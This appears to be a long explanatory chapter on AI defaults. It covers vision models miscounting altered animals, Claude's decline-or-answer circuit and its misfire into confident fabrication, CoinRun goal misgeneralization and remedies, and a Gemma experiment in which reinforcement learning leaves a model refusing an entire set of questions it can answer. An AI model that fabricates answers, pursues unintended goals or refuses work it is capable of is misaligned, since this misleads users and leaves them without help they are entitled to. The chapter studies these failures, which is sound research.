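On the original test, GPT-5 scored 31% overall, against 20% for the best of the first five models. Most of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%, while on animals it scored 5%. Among the models tested in CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, well below the 64.6% scored by Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open-weight model.

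Google's Gemini 3 models do considerably better on a similar test. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), a broad counting benchmark, includes 163 questions about things like a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.6% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 69.9%, compared with 48.5% for Kimi K2.6 and 35.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the Gemini architecture gives more weight to vision when it conflicts with knowledge. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may just be better at counting, since it was also far ahead on densely packed symbols, where it got 49% exactly right and most open models got less than 10%. Its advantage with the lobster also doesn't come from a general tendency to follow the picture. On questions about objects that weren't in the picture, where the right answer was zero, it scored 55.2%, the lowest of any model, while a small Qwen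 model from an earlier generation scored 95.6%.

The highest reported score on what appears to be the test by Vo and colleagues is 83.6%, by ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. The figure comes second-hand from AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles benchmark results. If it is right, it is much higher than GPT-5's score, but the improvement could partly reflect training on similar pictures. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models that had counted none of the altered animals correctly reached 22–35% after training on simple computer-drawn animals. Their gains on other altered items, such as logos, were smaller and less consistent.

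### Do the models simply see poorly?

The model may not detect the fifth leg in a picture, in which case it didn't have the defeater. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't rule this out, because a model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer correctly without detecting the legs.

Some of the results suggest weak vision. The models were less accurate on car logos, which are small in the picture, than on shoe logos (0.4% against 17.6%). On CounterCount's altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more.

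That most wrong answers are the usual number is a weak reply to this objection, because someone who can't make out a dog's legs would sensibly guess four. People do the same when they get only a glimpse. After seeing altered animals for 0.2 seconds, they counted the legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After two seconds, they gave the usual number only 5% of the time.

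One of Vo and colleagues' prompting experiments also suggests weak vision. They showed o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, told it that the labels were verified, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of usual answers fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only to 8%, so the model mostly stopped giving its default answer and still miscounted. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. This does not prove that it could see the legs, because three quarters of the test animals have five legs, and a model that always answered "five" after the hint would score 75% without using the image.

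Better evidence comes from inside a model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right on 95% of new pictures. When asked in words about the same kind of pictures, the complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model was still right 89% of the time, so the information apparently passed through the whole network without determining the answer.

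The classifier in this experiment may have detected traces of editing instead of legs, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing. Plain rectangles avoid that problem, and the classifier could tell four rectangles from five with 99% accuracy. But the complete model scored only 66% on rectangles, even though pictures have no usual number of them. Some of its trouble with legs therefore comes from a general failure to use the information the encoder provides, rather than from a default assumption.

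A language model processes its input as tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of the picture, and its attention heads set how much each token contributes to the processing of another. Alzahrani and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, the position that produces its answer gave 35% more attention to the patches containing the counted parts than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%.

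That is only a correlation, so they also increased the attention directly. If z is a head's attention score for a patch that shows the counted parts, they replaced it with

z + log α, with α = 2 or 3

The network exponentiates these scores before turning them into shares, so adding log α doubles or triples the patch's weight relative to the other patches. Some versions also hid the rest of the picture from the selected heads. All 14 open-weight models improved, by 3.3 points on average, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points.

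This supports the claim that the models had visual information they weren't using, but the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. The gain is also a best case, because Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model. The procedure also adds some information, because it uses boxes that people drew to mark the counted parts.

The largest improvements came from models trained to locate things before counting them. The two Molmo models can mark each object with a point. When they did this, they counted the legs of 83% and 90% of the altered animals correctly, compared with 46% and 49% over all attempts. The wording of the question affected how often they pointed. Across all the altered items, they pointed 39% of the time when asked "How many legs" and 63% of the time when given "Count the legs" or similar instructions, and accuracy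 rose from 29% to 45%. For the five commercial models, the same change in wording raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

Weak vision and an overly strong default probably both contribute to the miscount. They are hard to separate because the less clearly a model detects the legs, the more its answer depends on the assumption that dogs have four.

### The blue strawberry

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied the conflict by changing parts of the network and observing the effect on the answer. They used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked two questions about each. For the strawberry, the correct answer is "blue" to "What color is this strawberry here?" and "red" to "What color is a strawberry usually?"

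Five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters got the first question right at least 86% of the time. They also did well on the second question when the picture showed a normal red strawberry. When it showed the blue one, their accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%, because they often answered "blue". This is the opposite of the error with the dog, since the models relied on the picture when the question explicitly asked for prior knowledge.

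To find out how the network chooses, Lietzow and colleagues took the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly. They ran the model on both questions with the same picture and stored each component's output at the last token, where the answer comes out. They then repeated one run, replacing a single component's output with its output from the other run, a method called activation patching. If the answer changes, the component carried information that affected the choice.

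They scored each copy by its effect on Δ, the network's score for "red" minus its score for "blue":

R = (Δ after the copy − Δ before) / (Δ in the other run − Δ before)

Suppose "red" leads by 4 in the "usually" run and trails by 6 in the "this" run. If a component copied from the "this" run cuts the lead to 1, then R = (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3, so that component accounts for about 30% of the difference.

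Most attention heads scored close to zero, and the 2.5–4.8% that had a substantial effect were mainly in the second half of the network. Copying the output of one such head from the "this" run into the "usually" run often turned "red" into "blue". Copying in the other direction hardly ever turned "blue" into "red", which suggests that no single head is enough to bring up the stored color.

The decisive test was to remove heads. Lietzow and colleagues set the output of all the heads that promoted the switch to zero. In the "usually" run, the answer changed from the stored color to the visible one in 68–96% of cases, depending on the model. In the "this" run, the answer changed in only 0.8–7.5%. So these networks report what is in the picture unless a small group of heads brings in stored knowledge. (The "default" in the paper's title is this visual answer, not an assumption such as "strawberries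 are red".)

Some of the heads appear to redirect the flow of information, and a few later ones appear to directly raise the score of the answer word. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the redirecting heads move attention from the picture to the text when the question is about what is usual. In the PaliGemma models, attention stays on the picture and the heads extract different information from it.

The asymmetry is smaller in some other tests. When Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, removing those heads changed up to 41% of the visual answers in one model. On a second set of pictures, showing oddities such as a snowman in the desert, the pattern was the same but weaker, and there were only 17 to 33 usable cases per model. They acknowledge that the heads may partly respond to the wording of the question, and not only to a conflict between picture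 and knowledge.

### Why legs and strawberries seem to disagree

If a model gives the visual answer unless something overrides it, it should say that a five-legged dog has five legs, not four. One reason for the mismatch is that Lietzow and colleagues analyzed heads only on pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly. They left out cases where the model said "red" when asked about the blue strawberry in the picture, which is the same mistake as saying "four" about the dog. Their result explains how a model brings in stored knowledge when it should, but it may not apply to cases where a model does so when it shouldn't.

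Color is also much easier than number to read from a picture. Nearly every patch of a blue strawberry is blue, but to count five legs a model has to find each one, separate it from the others and keep a tally. A plausible explanation for both results is that models rely on the picture when they can easily read the answer from it, and on stored knowledge when they can't. This fits the poor results for large numbers and missing parts, and the benefit of pointing. It also means that training models to trust the picture more would be a poor general remedy, because it could make them even more likely to say that strawberries are usually blue.

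A direct test would be to remove the same heads while a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog. If the answer changed to "five", stored knowledge had been suppressing a correct count. If it changed to another wrong number, the model had probably never counted correctly and had answered "four" by default.

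## How Claude's default of declining to answer is switched off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declines to answer questions by default, but it sometimes drops this default when it should keep it. A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog makes the opposite mistake by keeping its default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces both Haiku's default and its override inside the network.

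Claude learned this default after its initial training. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, which rewards guessing. When researchers gave Claude the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about him, but the name of a sport is a likely next word. In further training, Anthropic taught Claude to act as an assistant that avoids such guesses. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologizes and says it can't find a definitive record of him.

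### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the layers of Claude that process information at each token. It uses 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many each respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers label a feature based on their interpretation of the texts on which it is active, such as "Texas" if the texts are all about Texas.

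An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly one feature raises or lowers the activity of another. The researchers remove weak connections and manually group features with similar meanings. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, one path leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin".

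The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the activity of a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### Batkin and Jordan

On the question about Batkin, two paths compete over the first word of the reply. Sports features push towards the name of a sport, while a group labelled "can't answer" pushes more strongly towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are usually active when the assistant disputes a question's premise or says it has too little information.

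The "can't answer" features get part of their input directly from features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant. This suggests that any question activates them. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the words of the name and to a general feature for first names. The network therefore seems to have two defaults, one that it can't answer a question and one that a name is unfamiliar.

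The researchers then asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, and Claude answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate groups of features labelled "known answer" and "known entity", which suppress the "can't answer" features. An attribution graph normally leaves out inactive features, so a graph for Jordan alone would not have revealed the suppression. The researchers found it by looking for the features they had already identified from the Batkin question.

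In Reiter's notation for default rules, the arrangement would be roughly

question(x) : ¬known(x) / decline(x)

or: if x is a question, and nothing shows that the answer is known, decline. The logistic model that predicted whether animals fly had no step that checks for contrary information, but here training seems to have produced one. Unlike a logical rule, however, it works by adding up signals of different strengths. A simplified version with invented numbers is

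activity of "can't answer" = max(0, 5 + u − k)

The 5 comes from the conversation format, u from the "unknown name" features, and k from the features that recognize a name. Suppose the model declines if the result is above 4. For Batkin, u might be 3 and k might be 0, which gives 8, so the model declines. For Jordan, u might be 0 and k might be 10, which gives 0, so the model answers.

### Turning the features up and down

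The table shows what happened when Lindsey and colleagues changed the features directly. The last two rows come from a second set of prompts, which asked Claude to name a paper by a particular researcher.

| Person in the question | Normal reply | Change | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
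| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" | Still doesn't decline |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" | Declines, if the change is large enough |

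The first row is good evidence for the circuit. The change gave Claude no information about Batkin, but it stopped the apology, and Claude went back to guessing. The results for Jordan are less clear. "Underspecified" is not quite a refusal, but the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which left little room for an apology.

Raising "unknown name" did not produce a refusal, which surprised Lindsey and colleagues. One possible reason is that the Jordan features were still suppressing "can't answer". In the simplified formula, raising u to 3 while k stays at 10 still gives 0. But the researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

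### A familiar name and a missing fact

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified were active for Batson. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and they suppressed "can't answer". In the simplified formula, a partly familiar name might have u = 1 and k = 3, which gives a result of 3. This is below the threshold of 4, so the model answers.

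Claude's default of declining to answer should give way only if the model can recall a paper that Karpathy wrote, but recognizing his name seems to have switched it off. A model that recognizes a name can usually also recall the fact requested, as with Jordan's sport, so familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether it can answer. Relying on familiarity is itself a default assumption, and it fails when the model recognizes a person but can't recall the particular fact the user wants. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this a "misfire" of the circuit.

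The error is a silent failure because the suppression that let the guess through also removed Claude's apology, which would have warned the user. Once the model is going to answer, it produces something plausible, in this case a real paper on the right subject, which is harder to recognize as wrong than an absurd answer. The user sees the same kind of confident reply as for Jordan.

Karpathy's paper is only one example, and the researchers don't estimate how many of Claude's false answers arise this way. They also leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a guess based on the names in the question.

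### The same signals in other models

Four months before the Claude study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

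They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal state into a small number of active features, much as the replacement model does. Each feature corresponds to a direction that researchers can add to the internal state. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature for how well it picks out known entities:

score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

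For unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and selected the highest, so that a feature that worked only for songs would rank low. In the smallest Gemma model, the top-ranked "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the top-ranked "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

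Adding the "unknown" direction made this model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction only slightly reduced refusals overall, but led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, yet the same directions changed how often the assistant version declined to answer. Later training had apparently connected refusals to a familiarity signal that the model already had, which suggests how Claude's circuit might have formed. Adding the "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, including in the attention heads that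 retrieve facts about it. The signal may therefore affect whether the model can recall a fact as well as whether it tries to answer.

Asking the model whether it is sure would not reliably expose a false answer. The smallest Gemma 2 model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar entity. But the model's internal state may still indicate that an answer is wrong. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activity just before an answer separated correct from wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains detectors to classify each entity in a long answer as supported or hallucinated.

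*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found features for the polite, apologetic wording of refusals, but none that marked a made-up answer. We would expect this if a made-up answer is just what the model produces when it fails to refuse. However, the autoencoder may have missed such a signal in the model.

### Does the network normally use these features?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The replacement model only approximates Claude, so each graph includes "error nodes" for activity that the features don't explain. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it could not have shown, for example, that an unfamiliar name reduces attention, as Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

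The replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps from those the original model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this for the type of replacement model used on Claude. In a toy network whose workings were known in advance, the replacement model turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. If the same thing happened with Claude, the direct connection from the conversation format to "can't answer" might stand in for a longer process in Claude itself.

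Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing for a collaboration of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, including the intermediate "Texas" step. They add that each graph shows how a model handled one prompt, so finding a general procedure requires studying many related prompts.

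*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) most directly challenges the role of known-entity features. Che and Li repeated the Gemma experiment and got a similar result, with the "unknown" direction raising the share of questions declined from 33% to 79%. Without the intervention, then, this model declined only a third of questions about unknown entities, so any default of declining is weak. But the intervention pushed the feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary prompts. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value at the name's last token, the share of declined questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. An extreme value at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

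They also paired questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. As in the blue strawberry experiment, Che and Li copied a feature's value, here from each unknown question into its known partner, and measured how much of the normal difference this reproduced. The "unknown" feature reproduced 12%, or about 3 of the 27.7 points, and the "known" feature reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The test can detect features that matter, since a set of features for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects reproduced 95% of the difference in another small model.

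Familiarity may still control refusals through a signal that no single feature captures. Che and Li tested this using the difference between a model's average internal states for known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying this signal reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. Other parts of the network may compensate when the signal is removed, which would make the signal look less important than it is.

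None of these tests used Claude, and Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features, which may carry more of the signal than a single feature. Their comparison of Batkin and Jordan also doesn't depend on extreme values, because the "can't answer" features already differed between the two prompts before any intervention. The interventions on Claude are more open to Che and Li's objection, since they too needed unusually large changes. Increasing the "known answer" features enough can make Claude invent a sport for Batkin even if their normal activity only partly explains why it answers.

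## A game agent that runs past the coin

A system can also have a default about what to aim for. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

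After training on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then placed the coin at random points in the level. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

This was the founding experiment on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Later studies, up to 2026, have tested remedies in similar games and produced a related failure in language models.

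*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent seems to have collected most of its coins by accident. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The agent's default was to run to the end, and seeing the coin somewhere else should have overridden that default. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had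 no use for.

### Two goals with the same score

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since it paid only for the coin. The trouble is that a different reward would have produced the same training. Consider two reward functions for an episode, meaning one attempt at a level:

R_coin = 1 if the agent touches the coin, and 0 otherwise

R_end = 1 if the agent reaches the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise

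| Episode | R_coin | R_end |
|---|---|---|
| Training level: the agent reaches the end, where the coin is | 1 | 1 |
| Training level: the agent dies or runs out of time | 0 | 0 |
| Test level: the agent runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 1 |
| Test level: the agent touches the coin, which ends the episode | 1 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions from what is on the screen, to increase the average reward

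J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes τ. In the training levels, R_coin(τ) = R_end(τ) for every episode, so J(π) is the same for every policy, and so is the gradient that determines each update. Developers who wanted an agent that runs to the end could have trained with R_end and, with the same random numbers, they would have got exactly the same agent. A million more levels of the same kind would not help. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can separate the two goals.

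The goal the agent learns therefore depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards, but it is hard to predict from this which goal a particular agent will learn. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young ran a much larger set of maze experiments with colored shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than color (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

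### Why the failure is silent

The agent crossed the level as skilfully as before, so its failure was harder to notice than if it could no longer jump. The missing points would reveal the problem, but often nobody measures how well a deployed system performs.

Low confidence isn't a good warning of this failure either. At each step, the network gives every possible action a probability, and nearly equal probabilities suggest that it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask for help when it was unusually unsure compared with its training. The agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

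The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They trained two helper programs on levels with moved coins to decide when an expert should take over. The first received the screen image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activity of a late layer in the agent's network. It called the expert more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). Its calls came mainly near ledges, where coins often lay.

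This evidence is indirect, since an earlier layer may still register the coin, or ledges may have been a good enough guide for the second helper. But it would make sense, because the agent never gained anything during training by distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. If Trinh and colleagues are right, the CoinRun agent lost the defeater before it chose an action, whereas the correct number was still detectable in the last layer of the open vision-language model that miscounted a dog's legs.

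### Moving the coin during training

One remedy is to include training levels that separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

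But two percent isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In two of them, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the right goal required different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the third, about 1% was enough.

This remedy works only if someone foresees what will change. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout and obstacles, but that variation didn't help because the coin was always at the end.

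### Looking for the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require developers to know the wrong goal in advance. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible result in a level and what the agent achieves:

regret(π, level) = best achievable average reward − average reward of π

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and the highest possible score is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it may well produce this mouse. Minimax-regret training is instead designed to minimize the policy's largest regret on any level. While the agent learns, another program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives the agent more of them. For the corner-running mouse, these are the levels with the cheese elsewhere,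 where its regret can be close to 1.

The adversary selects levels for high regret, not just low reward, because some levels are nearly impossible to solve. An adversary that selected only for low reward could keep choosing a maze with no route to the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

In theory, this works no matter how rare the revealing levels are. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy achieves zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mix of levels. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If the revealing levels make up at most ε of the training mix, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still be within ε of the best average performance.

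The experiments partly support this. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best achievable reward exactly, using an algorithm that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no such algorithm.

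A more realistic version estimates the best achievable reward from the agent's own best attempt. In the game with keys and chests, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. If an agent has never done well in a level, its best attempt falls short of the achievable reward, so its regret looks smaller than it is.

The simulator must be able to produce revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them, but developers don't have to know which levels are revealing. When the training mix contained no revealing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could edit ordinary levels into revealing ones.

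### Learning both goals, then choosing

When the training data fit several goals, another approach is to try to learn more than one of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) develops this idea into a method called DivDis for classifying images and text. Suppose every training photo shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier can label them all correctly by looking at the animal or by looking only at the background.

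DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, which must all label the training photos correctly. It also uses unlabelled photos from the new setting, where it pushes the heads to rely on different features. It minimizes

Σ (errors of each head) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance of each head)

The λs set how much each term counts. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the new photos reveal about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer while relying on the same background. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly all the new photos the same label.

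The program then selects the photos on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, for a person to label, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On tasks where a misleading feature predicted every training label, DivDis with four such labels did better than two methods that retrained a model on 128 labels.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the correct reward function.

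| Player | Got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement, but they calculated this from the margins by which each agent beat the script (16.2 points against 3.6). The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and they don't report how often it died on the way. They tested their own company's product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

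Both methods need examples from the new setting, though most can be unlabelled, so the coin must already have moved somewhere the developers can observe. The right goal must also be among the candidates, and a person has to recognize it unless the agent uses an average of them.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could also keep its faulty goal but ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues used a second agent as the mentor, which had trained on levels with moved coins and could take over for one step at a time. To decide when the first agent should ask for help, they tried five measures of its uncertainty about its next action, as well as a detector that scores how unfamiliar an input is, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal state.

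With any of these rules, the agent got more coins than it did without help. But at the same overall rate of asking, an agent that asked at random times did better than one that asked when uncertain, and about as well as one that used the detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin. Methods such as conformal rules set the threshold for asking more carefully, but no threshold can help much if the score doesn't respond to the coin.

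*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

The main advantage of asking a mentor for help is that it doesn't require predicting what will change. But the mentor must know what to do after the change, and the agent needs a signal for when to ask. On CoinRun, the available signals were poor. The results also don't account for the mentor's time, which would matter a lot if the mentor were a person.

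### Does the agent really have a goal?

The CoinRun agent's behavior may not be enough to show that it has a goal. The agent could just have learned which buttons to press for which pictures, and a script with no goal could also move right.

Langosco and colleagues word their definition cautiously, saying that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward. They also propose a formal test. It asks whether an agent's path τ is more probable if some goal produced it or if a simple device did, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. Goal misgeneralization then requires a low reward in the new setting and

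p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

On a small grid, the test correctly distinguished efficient paths to the wrong place from aimless wandering. But the researchers generated these paths by rule rather than with trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

A more practical defense is that a goal lets us predict what an agent will do in new situations. If the CoinRun agent's goal were to reach the end wall, it should stop there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes the agent better than "reach the end". But the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so the network's parts don't all seem to share one goal.

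The experiments by Brown and Young give stronger support. They trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or one and then another, and let each choose between pairs of objects. They then gave each object a score s for each agent, so that

P(choose A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs that the researchers had held back. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, so nothing required their preferences to be this consistent.

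Goals from early training also persisted. After an agent had learned to reach a second object, it still tended to prefer features of the first, even those that the second object lacked. Training a system on a new goal may therefore leave an old default in place. (All of this comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with one training run per agent.)

This evidence supports using "goal" to summarize the agent's behavior, but it doesn't show that the agent represents a goal internally or plans how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the distinction between goals and capabilities as a summary of behavior.

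### Language models with two policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built a similar ambiguity into a language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were identical under both labels.

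The researchers first trained the model on examples of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers.

The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. It still had the ability to answer the questions labelled B, because both labels required the same knowledge. Training on B instead produced Bob. The pattern also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets contained different kinds of questions instead of different labels.

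Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training changes only the weight wᵢ of each policy in a fixed mixture. Each weight depends on a score ηᵢ, and a higher score gives a policy more weight. Training changes the score at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. What a policy does on other tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so Alice's refusals on B cost her nothing. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight also gains faster, so its lead grows. This may be relevant to CoinRun, where an agent that happened to start with a slight tendency to run right could have had that tendency reinforced, although a real network doesn't choose from a fixed list of policies.

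Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is artificial. They taught the model to refuse, and neither character answered under both labels, so reinforcement learning had no fully helpful policy to select. The experiment shows that rewarding good answers on one set of tasks can make a language model useless on another set that it could handle, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does this.

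## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: the image model that preferred house numbers

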